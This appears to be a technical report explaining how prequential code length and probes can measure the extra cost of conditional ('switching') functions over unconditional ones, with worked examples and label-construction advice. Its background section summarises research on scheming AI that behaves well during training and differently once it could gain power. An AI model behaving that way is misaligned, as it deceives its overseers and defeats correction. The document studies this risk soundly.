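# Measuring the cost of conditional functions in neural networks with prequential code length

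## Background: code lengths, probes and conditional functions

A neural network trained on data from several environments may learn a single rule and apply it everywhere, or it may learn a switching rule, which identifies the environment from the input and applies a different rule in each. Both can do well in training but make different predictions when the environment changes. Prequential code length is the number of bits needed to transmit a set of labels when a model predicts each label after training on the labels already sent. If labels that follow the switching rule take more bits than labels that follow the single rule, the difference measures how much harder the switching rule is to learn.

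Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, built a small example of this from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to predict whether a digit is smaller or greater than 5. Apart from some noise, the digit's shape determines the label in every environment. Each digit also has a colour, whose correlation with the label varies between environments, and a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment. A network can use the shape alone, or it can memorise the watermarks, infer the environment from them and combine the shape with what it has learned about that environment. The second rule predicts better on the training environments but may fail in a new one. It also requires the network to learn more, and the amount grows with the number of patterns in the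 bank.

Such comparisons matter to people who argue about which goals training will give an AI system, because some of their arguments rely on simplicity. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, expect almost any training process to have a bias towards simple algorithms. Many goals fit the training data and few of them match the intended goal beyond it, so they expect that some unintended goal will usually be shorter to describe than the intended one. They worry most about a system that serves the intended goal while training can still modify it, and its own goal afterwards. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer's behaviour is conditional, since it acts one way in training and another when it has the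 opportunity to gain power. A bias towards simplicity does not necessarily count against schemers, however, because the goal behind conditional behaviour may itself have no condition. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent on a small grid always has the goal of reaching corner B, but it goes to corner A only in the episodes after which training could change it. How much a condition adds to the code length has to be measured, and whether training favours shorter codes is a separate empirical question.

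Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are often vague about what "simple" means, and he separates two senses. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and it depends on the language. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, and he leaves open how to measure it. The prequential code length is a third sense. It also depends on a choice, that of the training procedure, but anyone who can train the model can compute it.

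### Why a probability is a code length

In the usual setup, Alice has a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ, while Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels without error, in as few bits as possible.

A code gives every possible message its own string of bits. For Bob to know where one string ends and the next begins, no string may be the beginning of another. This limits how many strings can be short. If Alice uses "0" for one message, the string for every other message must start with "1", so half of the available strings are gone. A string of length ℓ uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of the available strings. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most 1, so they behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution defines a code in which a message of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, up to rounding, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain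 in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. For example, four labels with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

The rounding hardly matters. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that it costs at most one bit for the whole sequence of labels and not one bit per label, so they drop it and allow fractions of a bit. A label to which the model gave probability 0.9 then costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 costs 6.64. Adding up over the data gives

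L = −log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ).

This is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise in training, summed over examples. Software normally computes it with natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The baseline is the uniform code, which gives each of K classes probability 1/K. It uses log₂ K bits per label, or n log₂ K bits for n labels. For the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, which has ten classes, that is about 199,000 bits. Bob needs no information about the data to decode the labels.

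To do better, Alice needs a model that exploits the relation between inputs and labels, and Bob needs the same model, because he decodes using the same probabilities. Ignoring Bob's need for the model gives absurd code lengths. Blier and Ollivier recall that ordinary image classifiers can reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Such a network can give every random label a probability close to 1, so the labels would seem to need almost no bits, even though they have no regularity for any code to exploit. The missing bits are in the network's weights, which Bob does not have.

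### Sending the model, or retraining it

One solution is to send the model first. This is the two-part code, the original form of the minimum description length principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Alice encodes the parameters θ at a cost of L(θ) bits, then encodes the labels with the model those parameters define:

L(two-part) = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The best model is the one with the smallest total. A more complicated model takes more bits to describe, so it must save more than that by predicting the labels better, and the expected saving grows with the number of labels. Marty and colleagues write the expected total for a candidate model, leaving out the part that is the same for all candidates, as its description length plus N times its excess code length per label, where N is the number of labels. The rule that depends on the environment takes more bits to describe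 but fewer bits per label than the rule that reads only the shape. If it takes, say, 300 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, its total is smaller after 3,000 labels. With fewer labels, the shape-only rule has the smaller total, even though it predicts less well.

L(θ) is the difficult term. The obvious way to send a network is to send every weight as a 32-bit number. For a network with a million parameters, that takes 32 million bits, which Blier and Ollivier put at about 200 times the uniform code for the labels of CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The weights can be rounded or pruned, but L(θ) then depends on how well they are compressed, and in the results Blier and Ollivier collected, even the compressed networks stayed well above the uniform code.

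The prequential code avoids sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, the initial weights, an optimizer with its settings, and the random seeds. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained model's prediction. Bob decodes it with the same prediction. Now both of them have one labelled example, and both train on it in exactly the same way, so their models remain identical. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, Bob decodes it, they train again, and so on to the end. (In practice people retrain after blocks of labels, because retraining after every single one is expensive.) The total is

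L(prequential) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, and the labelled examples before i).

The product of the one-step predictions is a probability distribution over whole sequences of labels, so the prequential code is valid under Kraft's inequality.

Once Bob has the last label, he can run the training once more on all the data and obtain Alice's final model, even though she never sent it. Yang and colleagues stress that every bit in this code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. The model still adds to the code length, because the early labels take more bits while the model has not yet learned to predict them. If one plots the number of bits for each label against the number of labels already sent, the code length is the area under the curve. A regularity that the model learns after fifty examples therefore adds much less area than one that takes fifty thousand, even if the final accuracy is the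 same.

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". The term comes from Philip Dawid, who in 1984 proposed judging statistical methods by their successive predictions. Rissanen arrived at the corresponding code through data compression. Voita and Titov (2020) call it the online code in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* and credit it to a 1984 paper by Rissanen.

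### Eight labels by hand

The simplest example doesn't need a network. Suppose the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the model ignores the inputs and only counts labels. To calculate the probability that a label comes next, it takes the number of times that label has appeared so far, adds one, and divides by the number of labels so far plus two.

| Label | Value | Ones and zeros so far | Probability given to this value | Cost in bits |
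|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 3rd | 1 | 2 and 0 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 4th | 0 | 3 and 0 | 1/5 | 2.322 |
| 5th | 1 | 3 and 1 | 4/6 | 0.585 |
| 6th | 1 | 4 and 1 | 5/7 | 0.485 |
| 7th | 1 | 5 and 1 | 6/8 | 0.415 |
| 8th | 1 | 6 and 1 | 7/9 | 0.363 |
| Total | | | 1/72 | 6.170 |

The uniform code would take 8 bits, so counting saves 1.83 bits. Most of the code length comes from the first label, which the model predicts without any data, and the lone 0, to which it had by then assigned a low probability.

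The added one, called a pseudo-count, prevents the model from giving the 0 in fourth place a probability of 0/3, which would make that label's code length infinite. A network with a softmax output does not give any label a probability of exactly zero, but an overconfident one can give a few labels probabilities so close to zero that they account for most of the total code length.

The same labels also show how the two codes differ. In a two-part code, Alice first sends the number of ones. This takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, since there are nine possible values, 0 to 8. (Grünwald builds his first two-part code the same way in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, by naming one of nine candidate codes.) She then encodes the labels with a fixed probability of 7/8 for a 1, which takes another 4.35 bits. The total is 7.52 bits, compared with 6.17 for the prequential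 code. The two-part code is wasteful here because once Bob knows that there are seven ones, only eight sequences remain possible, and 3 bits would be enough to pick one out. Encoding with a fixed probability of 7/8 leaves code strings assigned to sequences that can no longer occur. The example illustrates a general point in Yang and colleagues' review, that two-part codes are usually not the best available.

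Prediction does not always save bits. For a sequence of four ones and four zeros, the counting model uses 9.30 bits, more than the 8 of the uniform code, because it adjusts its predictions to early imbalances that do not last.

### Representations, probes and learners

To apply this code to a neural network, we use the network's representations as the code's inputs and a probe as the model. A representation is the vector of internal activations that the network produces for an input, such as the output of its twelfth layer for a given sentence, and it is held fixed during the study. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict labels from these fixed representations. Alice and Bob both have the representations, and the code length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when a probe makes the predictions.

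Researchers usually scored probes by accuracy before they began using code length, but Voita and Titov show that accuracy can mislead. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict the part of speech of each word. They also trained probes on a control task that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can only memorise the tags. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. But the code length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags. Code length is useful for this report because it reflects how many examples a probe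 needs, and a large enough probe may well learn a conditional rule and an unconditional one to the same accuracy.

"The probe" is shorthand for the learner, which consists of the probe together with its initialization, optimizer, hyperparameters and stopping rule. Alice and Bob have to agree on all of these. A code length depends on the learner, just as a program length depends on the programming language, so changing the learning rate changes the number of bits. Marty and colleagues point out in a footnote that a learning algorithm can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task, in which case a complicated rule may have a short code length. To account for this knowledge, *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds the length of the shortest program that describes the learner to the prequential code length. The sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that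 produces the data. The added term can't be computed exactly, but it cancels when one compares two sets of labels under the same learner. The difference in code length still includes the effect of any tendency of the learner to learn one set of labels more easily than the other.

Fixing the representation also changes the question. Marty and colleagues' network starts from pixels and has to learn to detect the watermarks, whereas a probe starts from features a network has already learned. If the network's activations already separate the environments cleanly, a rule that switches between them may add very little to the probe's code length, however hard it was for the network to learn to tell them apart.

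### The definition of a conditional function

Let c be a function that assigns to each input the value 0 or 1, according to whether some condition holds. A conditional function applies a rule g where the condition fails and another rule h where it holds:

- y = g(x) where c(x) = 0
- y = h(x) where c(x) = 1

A conditional function's unconditional counterpart is y = g(x) for every x. The condition rate is the fraction of inputs with c(x) = 1. The code-length gap is the code length of the conditional labels minus that of the unconditional labels, both measured in bits with the same stated learner.

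The coloured digits nearly fit this pattern. With two environments, c identifies the environment, and g and h are the best predictions in each. The rule that Marty and colleagues analyse is a softer version, which weights each environment's prediction by the probability that the input came from that environment. Their alternative rule, which uses the shape, is not the unconditional counterpart as defined here, because it ignores colour altogether instead of applying g everywhere. A difference in code length between their two rules therefore reflects both switching and the use of other features. The definition above includes g in both the conditional function and its unconditional counterpart, so that only c and h are new.

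Whether a function is conditional depends on how one writes it down. Suppose the inputs are two bits, a and b, the condition is b = 1, g(x) = a, and h(x) = 1 − a. This function copies a unless b is 1, in which case it flips a. The single rule "answer 1 when a and b differ" produces the same labels, so the code length is also the same. If the representation has a coordinate that records whether a and b differ, a probe can learn these labels as quickly as it could learn a from a coordinate for a. If the representation has only a and b, a linear probe cannot learn the labels, and a larger probe usually needs more examples than it would need for a alone. The gap in code length therefore depends on the condition, the rules, the learner and the representation, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for all conditions.

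Code length also can't distinguish between rules that produce the same labels. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The rules "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" call for the same moves and earn the same reward in all of those mazes, so labels made from the moves have the same code length under either rule. Similarly, if a rule switches in deployment but the data contain only training inputs, the condition rate is zero, so the two sets of labels are identical and the gap is zero for every learner. Measuring how the switch affects code length requires inputs on which the condition holds and g and h disagree.

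## Deciding which two code lengths to compare

A code length depends on the learner, so a single one means little by itself. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) interpret a code length only relative to others from the same learning algorithm. A claim about the cost of a condition therefore rests on the difference between two code lengths, and three such differences are easy to confuse.

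| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Learner and inputs | Which function is cheaper to learn from this representation? |
| The learner | Labels and inputs | Does allowing a condition compress these labels better? |
| The inputs, with or without the condition | Labels and learner | How much of the cost lies in finding the condition? |

Below, L_A(y | x) is the code length of labels y under learner A when the receiver already has the inputs x, which here are representations.

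### Two label sets, one learner

The code-length gap is a difference between label sets:

gap = L_A(y_cond | x) − L_A(y_uncond | x).

Voita and Titov's comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags has the same form, and their results across ELMo's layers show that the difference in code length depends heavily on the representation. The random tags took 129,000 bits more than the real ones at the lowest layer, 419,000 more at the next (515,000 against 96,000) and 602,000 more at the top (717,000 against 115,000), although the tags and the probe stayed the same. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, and the lowest layer represents each word without its context, so a probe can probably identify the word more easily there. The number of extra bits a condition requires can vary between layers in the same way, so a reported difference is incomplete without the name of the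 layer.

### Two learners, one label set

Suppose instead that the labels stay fixed and one learner can express a switch while the other cannot. The plain learner might be a single linear probe. The switching learner might be two linear probes and a small gate, trained with them, that selects one of the two for each input. The saving from allowing a condition is

saving = L_plain(y | x) − L_switching(y | x).

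In a small example, a condition holds on two of eight inputs, and the label is 0 where it holds and 1 elsewhere. The plain learner is the counting model from the previous section, which ignores the inputs. The switching learner keeps one count for the inputs where the condition holds and another for the rest. The plain learner assigns the label sequence a probability of 1/252, or 7.977 bits, whatever the order of the labels. The switching learner assigns probability 1/7 to the six ones and 1/3 to the two zeros, for a total of 1/21, or 4.392 bits. It saves 3.585 bits, which means the labels are 12 times as probable under the switching learner as under the plain one.

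This works for any pair of learners. In Yang and colleagues' notation a code length is −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q is the learner's probability for the whole label sequence, so subtracting two code lengths divides one probability by the other:

2^(L_plain − L_switching) = Q_switching(y | x) / Q_plain(y | x).

Both probabilities are for the same labels given the same inputs, so their ratio is comparable to a Bayes factor, the number that multiplies the prior odds between two models to give the odds after seeing the data. Someone who gave the two learners equal odds at the start would end with odds of 12 to 1 for the switching learner. Similarly, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Grünwald treats the difference in code length between two models of the same data as the confidence in the choice between them.

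According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), choosing the shorter code is formally equivalent to choosing by Bayes factors when each model's distribution is a Bayesian marginal, which is the probability of the data averaged over a prior on the model's parameters. The counting model meets this condition exactly. It gave the eight labels in the previous section's table a probability of 1/72, which is the average of θ⁷(1 − θ) over θ from 0 to 1.

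A probe trained by gradient descent does not meet the condition, because at each step it predicts with a single set of weights instead of averaging over many. The ratio of predictive probabilities is still exact, but it does not correspond to any explicitly stated prior. This hardly matters for sufficiently regular models, because codes that plug in a single estimate and Bayesian codes both closely track the best fit in hindsight, as *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) explains. It matters more when the model is wrong. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) cites earlier work in which plug-in codes did substantially worse than Bayesian ones at selecting models in that case. If the labels do switch, a plain learner's model is necessarily wrong, so it would be unwise to treat the ratio as precise posterior odds.

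The switching learner has more parameters, but the prequential code has no separate penalty for them, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. The extra parameters add bits only if they make the early predictions worse, as happens in the small example when all eight labels are 1. The plain learner then takes 3.170 bits and the switching learner takes 4.392, because the switching learner's two counts each start from zero.

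The sign of the saving can also change as labels accumulate. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) encoded one set of labels with several probes at once, weighting each probe's predictions by how well it had predicted so far. A simple Bayesian mixture, which assumes that one probe is right for the whole sequence, gave much longer codes than a scheme that allowed the preferred probe to change along the way, so the best probe depends on how many labels have come before. A plain learner could likewise have the shorter code for the first thousand labels but the longer one after ten thousand, so it is worth plotting the saving as labels accumulate as well as reporting the total.

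### Why the ratio does not apply to two label sets

It is tempting to treat the code-length gap in the same way and conclude that a gap of 20 bits makes the conditional function about a million times less likely. The algebra does give a ratio:

2^gap = Q_A(y_uncond | x) / Q_A(y_cond | x).

A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the same observed data. Here, one learner assigns probabilities to two different label sequences, and the designer may have made up both.

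In the example with eight inputs, let the unconditional labels be all ones. The plain learner encodes them in 3.170 bits and the conditional labels in 7.977, a gap of 4.807 bits, or a probability ratio of 28. The switching learner encodes each set in 4.392 bits, so its gap is zero. It also saves 3.585 bits on the conditional labels compared with the plain learner, which favours the switching learner by 12 to 1. These numbers are consistent with one another. The ratio of 28 means only that the plain learner, before it had any labels, gave the all-ones sequence 28 times the probability of the conditional sequence. That resembles a prior more than evidence, and it forecasts what a network will learn only if we also assume that training selects functions in roughly these proportions.

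Marty and colleagues' calculation for the coloured digits contains both kinds of comparison. To estimate how many bits it takes to describe each candidate rule, they train a network on a separate data set with every feature shuffled except the one the rule uses. They then add the bits needed to encode the original task's labels using that rule. The original labels are the same for every rule, but the description lengths come from different data, so only the totals can be compared as codes for the same set of labels.

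### One learner, with and without the condition

A conditional function can be expensive because the learner has to find the condition, or because it has to learn a second rule. To separate the two, one can supply the condition c as an extra input and encode the same labels again:

saving = L_A(y | x) − L_A(y | x, c).

This is an instance of Rissanen Data Analysis, the method of Perez and colleagues. They consider a function f that adds something to the input, such as the answer to a subquestion, and call it helpful if L(y | x, f) is smaller than L(y | x). In one experiment, they shuffled the words of the input, and f restored their order. On MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither, the code for the labels was 75% as long as the baseline code with shuffled words and 50% as long with the order restored. The baseline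 code uses only the overall frequency of each label. It takes nearly 16,000 bits for 10,000 labels in three about equally common classes, so restoring the order saved about 4,000 bits.

Shuffling destroys information, whereas a probe can often work out the condition from the representation. Another experiment by Perez and colleagues is closer to that case. It uses CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images with questions such as "Are there more cubes than spheres?". A model could count the cubes and spheres in the image, but adding the two counts to the question still reduced the code length. It fell most for questions that compare two things, because the added answers settle those questions without the image. A condition can similarly reveal the label. If most labels are 1 where the condition holds, the condition predicts the label directly, and the saving overstates the cost of finding the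 condition. This is one reason to balance the labels.

The saving is one part of the code-length gap:

gap = [L_A(y_cond | x) − L_A(y_cond | x, c)] + [L_A(y_cond | x, c) − L_A(y_uncond | x)].

Suppose the conditional labels take 900 bits to encode, or 620 with the condition supplied, and the unconditional labels take 400. Finding the condition accounts for 280 bits of the 500-bit gap, and learning the second rule and combining it with the condition account for the other 220.

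A saving near zero can mean that the representation already makes the condition easy to find or that the probe cannot use the condition. In the previous section's example, where the rule flips a when b is 1, giving a linear probe the condition b again does not help. One remedy is to also give the probe a second copy of the representation, set to zero wherever the condition fails. A linear probe can then learn separate weights for the two cases.

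### Information beyond a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method for measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. Researchers had usually probed the two separately and subtracted the scores. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* shows how this can go wrong. In a sentence where "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb, a baseline that knows only each word's most common part of speech gets 75% of the tags right. An imaginary representation that encodes only the exceptions gets 25%. Subtraction gives −50 points, as if the representation contributed nothing, yet a probe with access to both would get every tag right. Conditional probing compares that probe with one that has only the baseline, which gives +25 points.

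The formal definition starts from a family V of probes, for example all linear ones. The V-entropy H_V(Y | B) is the lowest expected number of bits per label that probes in the family can achieve from the baseline B. The information in R beyond the baseline is then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, with the word embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information that the embeddings already contained.

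To study a switch, let B be the network's representation and R the condition. V-entropy depends on the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find it. If some probe in the family can compute the condition from the representation and switch on it, supplying the condition adds nothing and I_V is zero. The prequential saving may still be hundreds of bits, because a learner needs examples to discover the condition. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information leaves out sample efficiency and say conditional probing could be combined with description length.

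HotpotQA questions are meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and Perez and colleagues found that marking the relevant paragraphs shortened the code. For a pretrained model, the benefit grew with training and then shrank, probably because the model could learn to find the paragraphs by itself once it had enough data. Earlier studies that looked only at final performance had concluded that splitting up the questions helps little.

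V-information is never negative, because the family must include probes that ignore the extra input. Actual training doesn't guarantee this, and an irrelevant input may even lengthen the code. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the missing input with zeros so that both probes had the same number of inputs. This precaution is also worth taking when the extra input is a condition.

The probability ratio also applies to this comparison if the receiver could compute the condition from the inputs, because the labels are the same in both runs. If the condition comes from elsewhere, such as a hidden record of which environment produced each example, the reduction in code length also reflects any new information in that record.

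### Functions that agree on every input

None of these choices helps to separate two functions that agree on all the data, like the earlier rules for mazes with red doors. A code length depends only on the label sequence and on what sender and receiver share, so identical sequences have equal code lengths and the gap is zero. This is true of every code and every learner, however strongly the learner favours simple rules. (If the two runs use different random seeds, the measured gap may differ from zero, but the difference is noise.)

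Only inputs on which the two functions give different outputs can create a gap between the code lengths, and these may be rarer than inputs that meet the condition. If the condition holds on 10% of inputs and the functions agree on half of those, they differ on only 5% of inputs. Adding a million inputs on which the functions agree does not create a gap.

However, some of the extra bits can fall on inputs other than the separating ones. Under the counting model, the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 from the previous section takes exactly 3 bits more than eight ones. The first three labels take the same number of bits in both sequences, and the fourth, where the sequences differ, accounts for 2 bits of the gap. The last four labels account for the remaining bit. They are the same in both sequences, but a model that has trained on a 0 gives each later 1 a lower probability. Adding up bits only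 over the separating inputs would therefore miss a third of the gap.

### Labels from a designer or from the network

A designer can produce the labels by writing down c, g and h and computing each input's label under both functions. This gives two label sets that differ in a known way, as the code-length gap requires. But the network that supplied the representations may compute neither function, so a short code would show only that a function is easy to learn from the representations, not that the network uses it. Hewitt accepts this limitation, arguing that people adapt networks to many new tasks and that it is useful to know what they could easily extract. That position is reasonable when the question is which function the network would learn more easily with further training.

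To test whether a network already behaves conditionally, one can use its own outputs as labels. This gives only one label set. One would have to construct an unconditional counterpart, for instance by taking the rule the network appears to follow when the condition is false and applying it to every input, which involves guessing. It is more natural to keep the network's labels fixed and check whether a switching learner encodes them in fewer bits than a plain one, or whether supplying the condition shortens the code.

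When the labels are the network's own answers, probing earlier layers or the raw inputs is more informative than probing the last layer. In an ordinary classifier, the output is a linear function of the last layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer can reproduce the network's choices however complicated the switching was in earlier layers. It also helps to use the network's most probable answer as the label, because sampled answers contain randomness that takes bits to transmit under any learner.

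### Representations from before or after training

To measure how hard a conditional function would be for a network to learn in an upcoming round of training, the representations should be taken from the network before that training starts. They already contain whatever earlier training has provided. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining stores structure in the weights that later learning does not have to acquire, so the network can learn complex rules from less data.

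Representations from after the training give the function's code length for a network that has already changed. If the network learned to recognise the condition during that training, the switch may by then add very few bits. Using that small increase to explain why the network learned the condition would be circular.

Both sets of representations are useful for measuring what the training changed. With the learner and the labels fixed, the change is

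L_A(y | x_before) − L_A(y | x_after).

It is best to calculate the change in code length separately for the conditional and unconditional labels. If both code lengths fall by 300 bits, the training made the task easier in general and left the gap between them unchanged. If only the conditional code length falls, the training made this particular switch easier to learn.

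## Building matched conditional and unconditional labels

The code-length gap should measure the extra code length due to the condition, but conditional labels usually differ from unconditional ones in other ways. They may contain more ones, or follow a second rule that would be hard to learn even without a condition. Both label sets should use the same inputs in the same order, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends for any comparison of code lengths, though it also allows averaging over several orders. The other differences depend on how the designer constructs the labels.

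Suppose the inputs are representations of film reviews. The unconditional rule g labels positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, and the condition c holds if the film is a sequel.

### Flip, override or second rule

A condition can flip the label, so that positive reviews of sequels get 0 and negative ones get 1. The label is then the exclusive-or of g and c. The learner has to detect sequels and reverse its sentiment judgement for them, but it needs no new rule. If half the films are sequels, neither sentiment nor sequel status alone gives any information about the label.

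A condition can also override the label with a constant, so that every review of a sequel gets 1. The learner then has to detect sequels but can ignore the sentiment of their reviews. The conditional labels may even have a shorter code than the unconditional ones. With 512 sequels among 1,024 reviews, a learner that recognises sequels but cannot predict sentiment needs about 512 bits for the conditional labels and 1,024 for the unconditional ones. A negative gap can therefore be genuine if the condition is easy to detect and g is hard to learn.

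Finally, a condition can switch to a second rule h, such as "1 if the review mentions the director". The learner then has to detect sequels and also learn h from the reviews of sequels alone.

The table compares the three for 1,024 reviews and a condition rate of 10%. It assumes that g and h each give as many ones as zeros and that g, h and c are independent.

| Label where the condition holds | Labels that differ from g | Bits for a learner that knows g but ignores the condition |
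|---|---|---|
| Flipped, 1 − g(x) | 10% | 480 |
| Constant, 1 | 5% | 240 |
| Second rule, h(x) | 5% | 293 |

The last column is roughly the most that a learner can lose by missing the condition once it has learned g. A 200-bit gap would be less than half of that maximum for a flip but most of it for an override, so gaps from different kinds of conditional function are not directly comparable.

The inputs also have to include cases where the three conditional functions give different labels. If every review of a sequel in the data is negative, flipping the label and overriding it with 1 produce the same labels. If h disagrees with g on every review of a sequel, using h for sequels produces the same labels as flipping g. The data should therefore include both positive and negative reviews of sequels, and g and h should agree on some of them.

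### Matching the label entropy

The label entropy is the average number of bits per label under a code that uses only the class frequencies. If a share p of the labels are ones, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Balanced labels have an entropy of 1 bit each. If half the films are sequels, overriding their labels with 1 makes three quarters of all labels ones and lowers the entropy to 0.811 bits. Encoding 1,024 conditional labels then takes 831 bits instead of 1,024, which is 193 fewer before the learner has learned anything about the reviews. The counting model from the background section, which ignores the inputs, encodes the unconditional labels in 1,028.7 bits and the conditional ones in 835.6, a gap of −193 bits. The difference shrinks to 47 bits at a condition rate of 25% and 7 bits at 10%.

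Voita and Titov report compression as the length of the uniform code divided by the measured code length, which does not remove the effect of unequal class frequencies. Those frequencies alone would give the conditional labels a compression of 1.23. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) corrects for the same problem in a probe on a benchmark of 191 visual questions with four possible answers. The correct answers were A 71 times, B 70, C 27 and D 23. Their entropy is 1.267 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 1.386 for equally common answers. Assuming equally common answers would have overstated the probe's information by 0.119 nats per question, or about 33 bits over the benchmark.

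The best remedy is to match the class balance. Flipping the labels of sequels preserves the balance if half of the reviews of sequels are positive. Switching to a second rule h for sequels preserves it if g and h give the label 1 equally often among them. Overriding the labels with 1 can only turn zeros into ones, so on shared inputs the two sets cannot have the same balance unless they are identical. Their entropies can still match, because a set with one third ones has the same entropy as a set with two thirds. At condition rate r, this requires g to give the label 1 to a share (1 − r)/(2 − r) of the inputs, both among sequels and among other films. If half the films are sequels, the share is one third. Of 1,200 reviews, g would label 400 positive and 800 negative. The override would change the 400 negative labels among sequels to 1, which gives the conditional set 800 ones. A code that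 uses only the class frequencies needs 1,102 bits for either set.

The other remedy is to subtract each set's own entropy, n times H, from its code length. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, break down a probe's expected bits per label in a way that shows when this works:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

I(T; R) is the mutual information between the label T and the representation R, which is the number of bits that R provides about T. The last term is the number of extra bits needed because the probe's predictions q differ from the true probabilities p. The difference between two label sets therefore includes the difference between their entropies. Zhu and Rudzicz treat that part as a constant, which is fine for comparing probes on a fixed pair of label sets, as they do, but not for comparing the label sets themselves.

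However, if the representation fully determines the labels, I(T; R) equals H(T) and the entropy cancels. Suppose the probe learns both sets quickly and encodes each in 150 bits. The true gap is zero, but subtracting the label entropies, 831 bits for the conditional set and 1,024 for the unconditional one, changes it to +193. Subtracting entropy is right when the probe has learned almost nothing, but it introduces an error like this one when the probe learns almost everything. If the entropies can't be matched, it is safer to report the gap with and without the subtraction, and not to rely on a conclusion that holds in only one case.

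### The second rule and the condition by themselves

To see whether a large gap comes from a difficult second rule, one can label every review with h and subtract the code length of g from that of h. A flip does not need this control, because 1 − g is as easy to learn as g for any learner that treats the two labels alike. For a second rule, one can also encode h on the sequels alone, because a probe that learns h from 1,024 reviews may fail to learn it from the 102 sequels among them when the condition rate is 10%.

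The condition can also serve as the label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) uses a method by Lovering and colleagues to measure two features of a text, a target feature and a spurious one. For the spurious feature, the probe has to distinguish texts that have only that feature from texts that have neither. For the target feature, it has to distinguish texts that have both from texts that have only the spurious one. In each case the other feature is constant, so the probe cannot use it. Across the sentiment tasks, the code length of the spurious feature ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the target feature. This range is too wide to support a default assumption about how hard a condition is to detect.

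The same method removes unwanted cues. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) builds versions of MNLI in which a linguistic property, such as past tense, is the same in every example and so cannot help predict the label. If reviews of sequels happen to be shorter than other reviews, a probe might use length instead of detecting sequels, so the designer should choose reviews of similar length.

### Random conditions

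The random part-of-speech tags in the background section, where each word gets one tag, are an example of a control task, a term from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang draw the tags from the distribution of real tags, so the two label sets have similar class frequencies. On this task, a probe cannot do better than chance on words it has not seen in training. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they prefer probes with high selectivity.

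To adapt this to a conditional function, one keeps g and h and randomises only the condition. This can be done in two ways, which measure different things.

When the condition is shuffled across individual reviews, the learner can memorise which reviews it applied to, but this does not help it predict the label of the next one. If the condition flips 10% of the labels, the shuffled condition adds about 480 bits to the code length of 1,024 labels, even for a learner that already knows g. The code length under the shuffled condition minus the code length under the real condition is the number of bits the learner saves by finding the real condition. If the difference is close to zero, the learner has probably failed to find it.

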